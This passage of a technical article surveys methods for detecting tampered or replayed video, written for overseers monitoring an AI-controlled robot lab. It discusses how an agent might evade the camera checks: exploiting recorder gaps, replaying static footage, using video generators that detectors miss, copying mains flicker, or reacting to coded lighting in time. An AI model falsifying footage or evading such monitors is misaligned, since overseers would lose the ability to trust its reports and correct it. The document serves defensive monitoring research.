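Here I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is the brightness of the scene, and K is the pixel's fixed error. A pixel with K = 0.01 reads 1% too bright. The last term covers all other noise, most of which changes from frame to frame.

The test has four steps:

1. Take reference pictures with the camera. Run each through a filter that removes noise, and subtract the result from the original. The remainder, W, contains the fixed pattern and other noise.
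2. Estimate the fingerprint for each pixel as K̂ = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²), summing over the pictures. The random noise tends to cancel out, while K does not.
3. Extract W from the suspect frame in the same way.
4. Correlate it with K̂ × I, the pattern that this camera should have left in this picture.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take six pixels that show an evenly lit wall of brightness 100.

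| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error K | +2% | −1% | +1% | −2% | +1% | −1% |
| Expected pattern | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Remainder, genuine frame | +3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Remainder, pasted region | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Each row averages zero, so the correlation between two rows a and b is Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²). For the genuine frame, this is 14 / √(12 × 22) = 0.86. For the pasted region, it is 2 / √(12 × 12) = 0.17.

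In real pictures the fingerprint is much fainter than the other noise, and a true match might have a correlation of only 0.01. This can still be detected in a large image, because chance correlations among N pixels are typically about 1/√N, or 0.001 for a million pixels. The usual score, peak-to-correlation energy, divides the squared correlation at the best alignment by the average squared correlation at other alignments. For a correlation ρ, the score is roughly N × ρ², so a million pixels with a correlation of 0.01 score about 100.

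Analysts usually declare a match above 60. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues cite a validation on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras, in which the test recognized 97.6% of true matches at this threshold and wrongly accepted one in 100,000 false ones. An overseer using the same threshold to find tampering would miss about one in 100,000 pictures from other cameras but wrongly flag 2.4% of genuine ones.

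Small edits are harder to find. A pasted object of 100 by 100 pixels covers only 10,000 pixels. If genuine footage has a correlation of 0.01, an area that size would score about 1 even when unaltered, so a missing fingerprint there doesn't prove tampering. The analyst needs a larger region, a clearer signal or evidence from several frames.

The test's main advantage is that it looks for something genuine footage should contain, so it doesn't depend on how the forger made the false content. For this reason, Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, considers it able to detect all kinds of manipulation equally well. Even material copied from elsewhere in the same frame fails the test, because its noise doesn't match the pixels in its new position.

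### Honest cameras with weak fingerprints

Modern phones process pictures heavily before saving them, which can cause both false matches and missed matches. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that the international versions of four Samsung models, from the Galaxy S9 to the S10+, add the same diagonal pattern to their pictures. Most pictures from these phones therefore matched the fingerprint of a single S10. Pictures merged from several exposures were the exception, and could fail to match even their own camera. A fingerprint built from raw images, which skip this processing, eliminated the false matches and still matched 94% of the S10's own pictures.

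Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. Scores for the right and wrong phones overlapped substantially in every group. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average that the same picture received against other phones of the same model and software version. If a picture scores 90 against one phone and averages 80 against the others, its corrected score is 10. This improved identification, which suggests that each phone's own fingerprint survives under a pattern shared by all phones of that model. But they measured performance at a false-match rate of 5%, which they consider too high for forensic work.

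Video stabilization adds another difficulty because it shifts, rotates and scales each frame to counter camera shake, so the noise no longer lines up with the reference fingerprint. *Facing Device Attribution Problem for Stabilized Video Sequences* (2018) handles this by modeling the transformation. *A Hybrid Approach to Video Source Identification* (2017) notes that the fingerprint survives ordinary JPEG compression in photographs, but that methods for video are much less advanced.

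Overseers of a robot laboratory can avoid most of these problems because they choose the camera. They can bolt it down, switch off stabilization and merged exposures, and save lightly compressed video. They should measure the fingerprint before the evaluation and store it where the agent cannot reach it. They should also measure it again after every software update, because Loison and colleagues found that scores varied between versions of Apple's software.

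### Noise levels and compression

Pasted material may also have the wrong amount of noise. The light reaching a sensor varies randomly from moment to moment, and it varies more for bright pixels than for dark ones. A pixel's variance over time is roughly a × brightness + b, where a and b depend on the camera and its settings. If a is 0.1 and b is 1, a still surface of brightness 100 should have a variance of about 11. An object of the same brightness with a variance of 4 may have been pasted in.

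This check suits a fixed camera and a still background, but compression can smooth the noise away. Verdoliva also warns that noise intensity alone reveals little and can easily mislead.

Compression also leaves traces. An encoder divides each frame into small blocks, describes each block with a set of numbers, and rounds those numbers to multiples of a step size. Editing compressed footage normally means decoding it, changing the pixels and encoding the result again, often with a different step. Suppose the first encoding rounds to multiples of 5 and the second to multiples of 3. The values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur, although a single encoding with a step of 3 would have produced them. Pasted material with a different compression history may lack these gaps and so stand out from the rest of the frame.

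Deleting frames can also leave a trace in the video's compression. An encoder divides the video into groups of frames, stores the first frame of each group in full, and predicts most of the others from their neighbors. Suppose each group has 12 frames, and someone deletes three frames and encodes the video again. From the cut onward, each new group contains frames from two old groups. Prediction is less accurate across the old boundary, so the errors rise once per group, in a regular pattern that software can detect.

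Verde and colleagues combined two neural networks, one that identifies the encoding standard and one that estimates the quality level. The networks examine 64-by-64-pixel patches, and the system marks patches whose encoding history seems to differ from the rest. It found edits within frames with an AUROC of 0.94.

Legitimate software also encodes footage more than once, for example when a server shrinks files for storage. Verdoliva shows methods based on JPEG traces detecting edits in photographs but failing after slight compression or resizing. If a laboratory's overseers know that genuine footage passes through one encoder with fixed settings, they can treat any sign of a further encoding as suspicious. These checks can't detect false frames inserted before the first encoding.

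### Breaks in motion and repeated frames

To find missing or inserted frames, software can estimate how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If a gripper moves steadily at 5 pixels per frame and 60 frames are missing, it suddenly jumps 305 pixels. The detector compares each change in motion with the usual variation,

score = |change − average change| / standard deviation

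and raises an alarm when the score is too high. A cut made while nothing is moving leaves no jump.

To find duplicated frames, software reduces each frame to a short list of features, correlates the lists, and flags pairs that are too similar. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, which make about 162 million possible pairs, so some methods first compare averages over whole segments.

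It is hard to decide how similar two frames must be to count as duplicates, because genuine frames of an empty vault look almost identical. Their random noise should differ, though, because it arises afresh in each frame. Verde and colleagues list repeated noise patterns among the established signs of duplication. Overseers would need to remove the camera's fixed fingerprint before comparing the noise, since every genuine frame contains it.

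### What the surveillance studies found

*Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods published between 2013 and 2022. Their reported accuracies range from 75% to nearly 100%. The table gives a selection.

| Method | What it looks for | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion anomalies (2014) | Deleted, inserted or duplicated frames | 75% to 85% accuracy | Needs a static background |
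| Motion and prediction errors (2017) | The same | 83% accuracy | Worse under intense lighting |
| Comparison of frame differences (2017) | Duplicated frames | 98% to 99% recall | Fails if the copied clip shows a static scene |
| Sensor noise (2020) | Altered video | 96.6% accuracy | Unsuited to moving backgrounds |
| Neural network (2022) | Deleted, inserted or duplicated frames | 98.5% to 99.9% recall | Handles one type of forgery per video |

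These figures come from tests on different videos, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the test sets were also very narrow. All 160 clips used to test the 2014 method were made from two original recordings. Tayfor and colleagues favor a system with 98.7% accuracy, but it compares video with Wi-Fi signals rather than examining the footage itself. They hope to obtain real CCTV footage and test all the methods on it.

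The weakness with static scenes matters most for guarding tasks. A camera pointed at a diamond should record almost no movement for hours, so duplicated frames are hard to tell from genuine ones. Footage of a robot assembling something contains much more movement for the motion tests to analyze.

### Footage from a video generator

Generated footage has no splicing point, so detectors look for differences between generated and real video. Some check fine detail for faint artifacts that a generator may leave. Others measure how the picture changes over time, or use a model that handles both images and text to assess whether the scene looks real.

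Most of these detectors learn from examples, and they often learn traits specific to the generators that produced those examples. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 22 detectors on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on others. All but one had an AUROC above 0.98 on Open-Sora. Their average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.92 over 20 open-source generators, including Open-Sora, and to between 0.52 and 0.94 over 11 commercial or other closed ones. Five of the detectors show how much the drop varies.

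| Detector | Open-Sora | Open-source average | Closed-source average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CNNSpot | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DeCoF | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| ForgeLens | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Training on more generators helps, but detectors still lose accuracy on unfamiliar test sets. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, trained nine detectors on ten generators. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 99% on those ten and from 62% to 94% on 29 unseen test sets. The researchers found that a standard detector's internal features differ by generator, which likely explains the drop. A simple classifier given those features and only five examples from each generator could identify which of the ten had made a video 74% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

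Their own detector, FORGE, is trained with some of those features disturbed, specifically the ones that identify the generator but matter less for telling real video from fake. This pushes the detector toward signs that generators have in common. FORGE was right on 99.2% of videos from familiar generators and 93.9% from the unseen test sets, but only 75.2% on OpenAI's Sora 2. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) reports similarly moderate results for another recent generator, Google's Veo 3.1, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.84.

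Detectors do much worse on harder tests. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frame of a real video and a description of what followed. They tested seven detectors that had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests. On the new fakes, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate the fake as more genuine than the real video. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the detectors caught an average of 3% to 8% of the fakes.

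Liang and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to detect generated video. On average, the models caught 70.5% of fakes made from text alone, 42.7% of those made from a real first frame, and 28.3% of those made from real first and last frames. Using real frames resembles the threat in a laboratory, because an agent with access to the camera's recordings has plenty of them to start from.

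*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos after simulated sharing on social media. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best detector caught 14.1% of the fakes. If 1% of episodes contained generated footage, only about one in eight of that detector's alarms would be correct.

Some of the false alarms came from common camera faults. Liu and colleagues included real videos with effects such as autofocus hunting and low-light grain. One detector, D3, had a false-alarm rate 39 percentage points higher on these videos than on ordinary real ones. Models that judge the content of a scene instead missed more fakes when the video resembled CCTV, war, crime or disaster footage, where poor quality and chaotic motion are normal.

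People are not a reliable fallback for spotting fake footage. In a small trial by Liu and colleagues, 225 viewers judged 22 clips with 54.7% accuracy, no better than calling every clip fake.

### After recompression

Compression can erase the faint traces that detectors use, but the effect depends heavily on the detector and on how many times the footage is compressed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the AUROC of WaveRep, a detector that uses fine detail, fell from 0.93 before compression to close to 0.5 after five rounds. Compression had little effect on D3, which measures changes over time, but its AUROC was never good, staying near 0.69 throughout.

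A single round of compression does less harm. FORGE's AUROC on five unseen test sets was 0.90 under light compression and 0.88 under stronger compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose average AUROC of 0.97 hardly changed on one dataset and declined gradually on another, but stayed above 0.92. The detector in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) was less robust, and its accuracy fell to 74% under strong compression.

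Locating an edit is harder than detecting that a video is fake. *VICA* (2026) marks the regions of a real video that AI has altered. The overlap between the marked and altered regions fell from 72.7% to 61.4% of their combined area after one round of standard compression.

The compression data alone can provide a weak first check that takes little compute. In *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a detector that used only this data had an average AUROC of 0.64 on unseen generators, ranging from 0.45 to 0.90.

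Liu and colleagues' repeated compression makes the problem look harder than it needs to be for a laboratory, where footage can go straight from the camera to the overseers' storage. Their results from a single round of compression are more relevant there. But their benchmark also shows that a clean recording does not guarantee reliable detection. Skyra-RL, a detector that explains its judgments in words, fell from an AUROC of 0.74 on Ma, Xue and colleagues' benchmark to 0.63 on the new videos before any of this compression.

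### Do these methods carry over to learned tamperers?

People made the forgeries in these studies or ran the generators that did. Whether the methods would catch a learned tamperer is therefore a matter of argument, and the argument has four premises:

1. Forging leaves traces in the footage.
2. Those traces differ from the traces of honest processing.
3. The detector responds to them.
4. The forger does not remove them.

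An agent may discover by accident that it can edit footage. For example, a robot might have permission to restart its recording software, which leaves a two-second gap in the video. If these gaps sometimes hide a dropped object, training may reward the robot for restarting whenever it fumbles.

After a gap in the footage, the object and the arm jump to new positions, and existing motion tests respond to such jumps. Unless overseers have used those tests to reward or select agents, the agent has not been trained to hide the jumps. A single gap is weak evidence of tampering, because recorders also crash by themselves. Overseers can measure how often gaps occur in the trusted set and then check whether the agent's gaps cluster around difficult moments.

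The main exception is duplicated footage of a static scene. It may leave too little trace for the methods in Tayfor and colleagues' review to detect, even if the agent found the trick by accident.

When an agent has a strong video generator, the first assumption to fail is that the detector responds to the traces of generation. Many benchmarks show that detectors miss the output of generators that were not in their training data, and overseers may not know which generator an agent would use. Detectors also do not reliably distinguish tampering from honest processing, since they raise false alarms on real videos with camera faults.

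Traces of forgery may also disappear as generators improve, even if no one tries to remove them, because developers train generators to make video that resembles real footage. Liu and colleagues point out that a generator whose output matched real video in both fine detail and content would leave nothing to detect. They recommend building signatures into generators, but a signature helps only if the agent uses a generator that has one. An agent trained against a detector may also learn to produce forgeries without the traces that detector can find.

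The noise fingerprint depends only on genuine footage carrying the camera's pattern and false footage lacking it, so a detector doesn't need to recognize the forgery. There is no obvious reason a generator would reproduce the errors of individual pixels, even when it starts from a real frame. None of the benchmarks above tests this, because they don't supply reference fingerprints for the cameras. A laboratory could test it cheaply by using several generators to continue footage from its own camera and scoring the results against that camera's fingerprint.

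The camera fingerprint is the most promising passive check against generated footage, but it is unproven. It can show only which camera took a picture, so old footage from the same camera would still pass. Cryptographic signing inside the camera applies the same idea more strictly, by making later changes to the file detectable.

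## Replayed footage and proof that a picture is live

*Replay* means showing overseers old genuine footage as if it were live. An agent that has failed to guard the diamond could send them yesterday's recording of the vault. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a talk announcement from a University of California research center, mentions intruders who replayed security video while they worked undisturbed. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) describes two public demonstrations, in 2013 and 2015, in which security researchers replaced a surveillance camera's live feed.

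Replayed footage passes the noise-fingerprint test, and its compression and motion look normal because nobody has edited it. The camera's cryptographic signature also stays valid, although overseers could catch the replay if the signed data included the time. The signed time doesn't help if the agent plays the old footage on a screen in front of the lens, because the camera films the screen and signs the new recording with the current time.

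Searching for repeated frames doesn't help much because it causes too many false alarms when the scene is static. Comparing the random noise in the frames works only if overseers still have the original recording.

Overseers therefore need a *freshness signal*, something in a recording that shows when it was made, such as a clock on the wall. Some freshness signals are already in the room, and overseers have to add others.

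### Flicker from the mains

Mains electricity alternates at about 50 cycles per second in much of the world and 60 in the Americas. A lamp receives the most power when the current peaks, which happens twice per cycle, once in each direction. It therefore flickers 100 or 120 times per second, too fast for people to notice.

The mains frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same across a whole grid at any moment. A record of it works as a timestamp. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, model the drift as

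dX = θ(μ − X) dt + σ dW

Here X is the current frequency and μ is its long-run average. The first term pulls the frequency back toward the average at a rate set by θ, and the second adds random disturbances of size σ.

A camera that takes 30 frames per second can record a 100 Hz flicker because of aliasing, in which sampling a fast signal slowly produces a false slow one. The flicker appears at |100 − 3 × 30| = 10 Hz, and if the mains frequency rises from 50 to 50.02 Hz, it moves to 10.04 Hz. On a 60 Hz grid, the same camera would record the flicker at |120 − 4 × 30| = 0 Hz, which looks like constant brightness.

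A rolling shutter provides more information. Most cameras of this type read the sensor chip row by row, so each row records the light at a slightly different time. Row r of frame n has the time

t = n / (frames per second) + r × T / H

where T is the time needed to read the whole frame and H is the number of rows. If the camera reads 1,080 rows in 20 milliseconds, successive rows are about 19 microseconds apart. A 100 Hz flicker completes two cycles during that reading, so it leaves two faint bright bands across the frame.

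To recover the frequency, Wyton and Rehman's software subtracts each row's average brightness, which removes the static scene. It then puts the rows in time order, allows for the idle time between frames, and halves the flicker frequency it finds. The result had an average correlation of 0.98 with simultaneous electrical recordings.

Overseers can then compare this trace with a log of the grid, which they can make themselves by recording the voltage from a wall socket. For a supposedly live feed, they correlate the trace with the log at the current time, and a low correlation suggests replay. To find out when the footage was recorded, they can slide the trace along the log and look for the best match.

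How well this works depends on the scene. In *Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices*, Moysiadis, Karantaidis and Kotropoulos (2023) filmed four ten-minute scenes with an ordinary action camera and compared the frequency recovered from the footage with that of the mains.

| Scene | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Well-lit, with a moving jacket | 0.997 |
| Cluttered, medium light, with a person moving | 0.87 |
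| Dim hallway, with a person moving | 0.81 |
| The cluttered scene in dimmer light | 0.73 |

Moysiadis and colleagues chose the processing settings separately for each video, so overseers using fixed settings should expect somewhat lower correlations. They also turned off the camera's anti-flicker feature. A simple light sensor outperformed the camera, with a correlation above 0.99 in every eight-minute test, so it could supply the log in a laboratory where the mains are hard to access.

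### Testing a claimed recording time

Wyton and Rehman built a neural network that judges whether a recording's mains signal looks natural, and a separate tool that compares the signal with a grid log to check a claimed recording time.

The network accepted 93% of genuine audio recordings and 100% of genuine videos that it had not seen in training. Simple baselines that only checked for a mains signal accepted 53% of the recordings and 15% of the videos. The genuine videos came from a collection of only 11 clips, some of which Wyton and Rehman used for training.

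These figures don't measure recall. For that, Wyton and Rehman used artificial signals of five kinds:

- no mains signal
- a flat signal that doesn't drift
- a sudden break in the signal's phase
- a signal from the wrong type of grid
- a splice of two signals

The network distinguished genuine from false signals with 99% accuracy for audio and 89.4% for video. Most of its video errors came from confusing genuine and flat signals.

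A complete recording from yesterday fits none of the five kinds. Its mains signal is natural, so the network should accept it. The network might still detect an agent that switches from live to old footage during a run, because the flicker's phase would usually jump at the switch.

Comparing a recording's mains signal with a grid log is the real test for replay. For audio recordings with a usable mains signal, this comparison separated correct from false claims about recording time with an AUROC of 1.0 and could locate an unknown recording time to within about a second in a 24-hour log. Only 38% of the recordings had a usable signal, and the AUROC over all 40 recordings in the test was 0.774.

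The evidence for video is more limited. In one scene, the flicker matched the grid log and correlated at 0.80 with the hum in the same recording's audio. The system also raised no false alarms on 91 genuine recordings when Wyton and Rehman gave it the correct grid. That check tests whether a video comes from the claimed grid, so old footage from the same laboratory would pass it.

Generated video also flickers. Wyton and Rehman examined 100 clips from each of six generators and found that flicker strength distinguished them from real video with an AUROC of only 0.51. Flicker is therefore no evidence that footage is genuine, and a lack of it is weak evidence of tampering because dim light or some frame rates can hide it. Overseers have to check whether the flicker pattern matches the log.

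A laboratory can make replayed footage easier to detect by putting a strongly flickering lamp in view and choosing a suitable frame rate. Short replays would still be hard to detect, because the mains frequency changes so little in two seconds that the trace has few features to match against the log. The jump in phase is more useful than the log for detecting these replays.

### Comparing video with Wi-Fi signals

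Movement in a room changes the Wi-Fi signals that pass through it, because bodies reflect and block radio waves. Lakshmanan and colleagues built SurFi, a system that checks whether the movement on video matches these changes. If a burglar opens a safe while the video shows someone waving, the video should not match the Wi-Fi signals.

A Wi-Fi receiver measures how the signal changes between transmitter and receiver, about 1,000 times per second. Software separately tracks 25 points on each person's body in the video and selects the point that moves most. SurFi relies only on the Wi-Fi to decide when an event has begun, since the video may be false. It then compares three features:

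- The start times must agree within 2.5 seconds.
- The end times must agree within 2 seconds.
- The main frequencies of the movement must agree within 0.25 Hz.

Each match earns one point, so an event scores from 0 to 3. SurFi averages the scores of several events and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

Lakshmanan and colleagues tested SurFi in an office 4.9 meters wide and 2.6 meters long. Four people moved an arm, thumped a table or clapped at a set pace. Average scores for the three activities were between 2.5 and 2.8 when the video was live, and about 0.8 when it showed a different activity. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SurFi caught 36% of replays using one event and 98.8% using five.

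The false alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only 252 genuine trials in total. Even if 252 independent trials produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Lakshmanan and colleagues also made the five-event sequences by joining single events at random, rather than recording new sequences.

SurFi assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the Wi-Fi measurements. In 2019 the researchers knew of no attack that did so, but an agent with access to the laboratory's network might reach both the video and the Wi-Fi measurements. The receiver's position also matters, because one placed 0.9 meters from a corridor picked up people outside the room, while receivers 3.6 and 5 meters away did not.

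In every simulated replay, the old video showed a different activity from the one in the room. But a robot makes much the same movements in every run, so footage of a successful insertion could match the Wi-Fi record of a failed one. Overseers could add a freshness signal of their own by forcing the robot to pause at random moments, which would make runs easier to tell apart.

### Random changes in the light

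Michael, Hao and colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Copenhagen use lamps to add such a signal. In *Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025), they vary a lamp's brightness slightly according to a secret random code. Any camera in the room records these changes, so the method works without controlling the camera.

The brightness of a pixel in a still scene is

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

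Here l is the lamp's normal power, c(t) is the code, r is how strongly that part of the scene reflects the lamp's light to the camera, and n(t) is noise. Someone who knows the code can recover r by multiplying each brightness by the code, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the squared code values:

r = Σ(c × y) / Σ(c²)

The table gives an invented example with eight frames and a true r of 2.

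| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current code | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Live pixel | 103 | 101 | 98 | 102 | 99 | 97 | 102 | 98 |
| Replayed pixel | 102 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 102 |

For the live pixel, the sum is 16, so r = 16 / 8 = 2. The replayed pixel contains an older part of the code, and its sum is 0. The current part of the code is therefore missing from the replay, even though the replayed pixel's brightness varies just as much.

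Software can also compare the footage with every part of the code to find the best match, which shows when the footage was recorded. In one test, Michael and colleagues edited an interview so that answers from an earlier sound check appeared to follow new questions, and the code showed that the answers had been recorded before the questions.

Calculating r for every pixel produces a picture of the scene as if only the coded lamp lit it. Objects pasted into the video usually look black in this picture because they don't vary with the code. Old footage played on a screen in front of the lens should also look black, since the screen makes its own light, but Michael and colleagues did not test that case.

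In most of their experiments, the researchers analyzed 450 frames at a time, or 15 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Matching the code works better than recovering the picture under heavy compression, fast movement or strong light from other sources. Outdoors, sunlight was too strong for the researchers to detect the code in the frame as a whole, but they could still find it in shaded areas.

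The code varies between 2 and 9 Hz. Slower changes might trigger the camera's automatic exposure, and faster ones would approach the 12 Hz limit for a camera that takes 24 frames per second. The researchers also made the code weaker at the frequencies where people notice flicker most. An audience of more than 100 people at a public event did not notice it.

A robot laboratory doesn't need such subtle changes unless people work there, so it could use much larger ones, which would be easier to detect in a shorter clip. It could also give each of several lamps its own code, so that a false picture would need the correct shadows and reflections for every lamp.

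### Shaking the camera

Overseers can also apply their random signal to the camera. *Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes a test for detecting face-swapping software in video calls. The test makes the caller's phone vibrate in a random pattern, which slightly blurs the video. A real face blurs along with the rest of the picture, but a software-generated face follows the pattern less closely.

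On a dataset with 15 people, eight phone brands and five face-swapping programs, the test was more than 95.2% accurate and took less than five seconds. Xie and Luo did not design it to detect replayed footage, but old footage sent in place of the live picture would lack the new vibration pattern.

A laboratory camera could use random changes in zoom or exposure in the same way. These would expose old footage inserted into the video feed after the camera, but not footage played on a screen in front of the lens, because the camera would blur or enlarge the screen just as it would a real scene. Random changes in room lighting would work better against a screen.

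### Adding small random inputs to a machine

Control engineers studied replay attacks in factories and power plants before AI agents became a concern. The Stuxnet malware of 2010 drew attention to attackers who damage equipment while operators see normal sensor readings. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) explain in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* that replayed readings from a system in a steady state look statistically correct, so ordinary detectors can miss the attack.

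An ordinary detector uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading from past readings and the commands sent to the machine. The *residual*, z, is the actual reading minus the prediction. For a single sensor, the detector calculates

g = Σ z² / P

where P is the residual's normal variance and the sum covers the last N readings. In normal operation, g averages N. The detector raises an alarm when g passes a threshold.

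Old readings may disturb the predictions at first. In many systems, though, the filter soon adjusts, and the residuals return to normal. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the condition, which depends on the matrix

𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

A describes how the machine changes by itself, B the effect of commands, and C what the sensors measure. L and K are the settings of the controller and the filter, and I is the identity matrix. If 𝒜 is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any error to zero, the detector eventually catches replays no more often than it raises false alarms. If 𝒜 is unstable, the error grows and the detector catches the replay on its own.

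For the stable case, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009 that engineers call *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small random input to each command, and the sensors should show its effects. Replayed readings show the effects of old random inputs, so they do not fit the predictions. Mo and Sinopoli developed the method with others in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014) and *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (2015).

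The random inputs make control less precise. Suppose a machine should stay at position 0. At each step it moves by the command u plus a random disturbance with variance 1, and the sensor adds noise with variance 1. If the cost of control is the average of x² + u², where x is the position, the best possible controller has a cost of about 2.24. With random inputs of variance q, the formulas in the survey by Liu and colleagues give

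cost = 2.24 + 2.62q

average of z² / P during a replay = 1 + 0.78q

The increases in control cost and in the average of z² / P are both proportional to q, so better detection means a higher control cost. At q = 0.34, the control cost is 40% higher, and the average of z² / P rises from 1 to about 1.27. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches slightly more than half of replays from 100 readings and about 95% from 400. A detector that also uses the exact values of the random inputs would need fewer readings.

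*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) simulates a different system, with random inputs that also raise the control cost by 40%. Without these inputs, the statistical evidence of a replay faded to zero, but with them it stayed above a minimum that grew in proportion to their variance.

The method is harder to use on real equipment. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, worked with a scaled-down city water network. An ordinary detector missed a leak when an attacker replayed readings from the network's sensors and valves. The researchers designed small random changes to the valve settings that would still give customers the water they needed. They note that this approach doesn't suit every system, such as one that can only switch equipment fully on or off.

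Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe another form of active detection, in which defenders keep changing how the system itself responds. In a robot laboratory, overseers might vary the friction of a drawer between runs. The survey by Liu and colleagues also covers a method that scrambles each sensor's output and unscrambles it on arrival. The method doesn't affect control, but it can't detect a false scene in front of the sensor.

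To apply these ideas to an AI agent, the overseers would have to add the random inputs themselves. In a power plant, the trusted controller issues the commands and adds the random inputs, but in a robot evaluation, the agent issues the commands and may also be the tamperer. The overseers could add small random movements after the agent's commands, using equipment the agent cannot control, and then check that the camera shows them. Or they could move something else in the scene, such as a turntable under the object.

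### How much randomness is enough

Ahmed and colleagues compare physical watermarking to challenge-response, a common security method in which one side sends something unpredictable and the other must answer correctly. When a lamp provides the watermark, the challenge is a random pattern of light and the response is the camera's picture.

Suppose the overseers use k random bits to switch the lamp between bright and dim. If the agent chose its footage before the overseers drew the bits, each bit has a one in two chance of matching. The chance that the whole pattern matches is

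(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ᵏ

With 20 bits, this is about one in a million. At four changes per second, the test takes five seconds.

In practice, overseers also have to allow for mistakes in reading the lamp. If they misread 2% of bits in genuine footage, requiring all 20 to match would cause a false alarm 33% of the time. Allowing up to two errors reduces this to 0.7%. But more patterns now count as a match:

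(1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or about one in 5,000

The three numbers in the brackets are the ways to have no errors, one error and two errors.

An agent might also have a large archive and pick the clip that fits best. With 10,000 old clips, about two would pass this test by chance. If the test used 40 bits and allowed three errors, the chance that any of the clips would pass would fall to about one in 10,000. The false alarm rate would be 0.8%, and the test would take ten seconds.

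The calculation assumes that the bits are independent and unpredictable. Liu and colleagues describe random inputs that depend partly on earlier ones, which gives engineers more freedom to limit the effect on control. However, stronger dependence makes the signal's future values easier to predict from its past ones.

### Public and secret signals

Whether a freshness signal works against an agent that has learned to tamper depends mainly on what the agent knows about the signal and when it learns it. Anyone on the grid can measure mains flicker, but a random lamp pattern is secret until the lamp changes. The table compares these signals, assuming the camera and the check work reliably.

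| What the agent can do | Mains flicker | Random light | Random light with a short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show old footage unchanged | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Copy a signal that it can measure or predict | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Observe the light and make a matching picture too late | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Observe the light and make a matching picture in time | Missed | Missed | Missed |

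An accidental tamperer would probably be in the first row. For example, a robot might find that an action freezes the camera's software, which then repeats old frames. If nothing in training rewarded the robot for copying the mains flicker, we have no reason to expect the repeated frames to match the current log.

A tamperer that plans ahead could account for the mains signal, because it is easy to measure. Wyton and Rehman exclude a forger who adds a genuine mains signal from the right grid and time. A random light pattern defeats a plan that fixes the footage in advance, because even a perfect model of the vault cannot predict bits that the overseers have not yet drawn. But a tamperer could also plan to react to the light once it changes.

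In the control literature, *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) shows that the original random-input test catches attackers who only record and replay readings, but can miss those who also learn how the system behaves. Learned agents may be good at that kind of modeling.

Response time is therefore as important as randomness. If a genuine frame reaches the overseers 60 milliseconds after the lamp changes, plus or minus 10, a deadline of 80 milliseconds would accept nearly all genuine frames. An agent would have to sense the change, make a fake picture and deliver it within those 80 milliseconds. Overseers can keep the deadline tight by using a direct cable with a steady delay.

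A deadline alone may not be enough against a capable agent. Xie and Luo describe face-swapping software that already alters live calls, and a case where criminals used it to obtain $25 million. If a lamp has only two settings, an agent could prepare both pictures in advance and then choose between them. Several lamps, random brightness levels and moving objects make preparation harder because the number of possible pictures grows quickly. Ten lamps with four brightness levels each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

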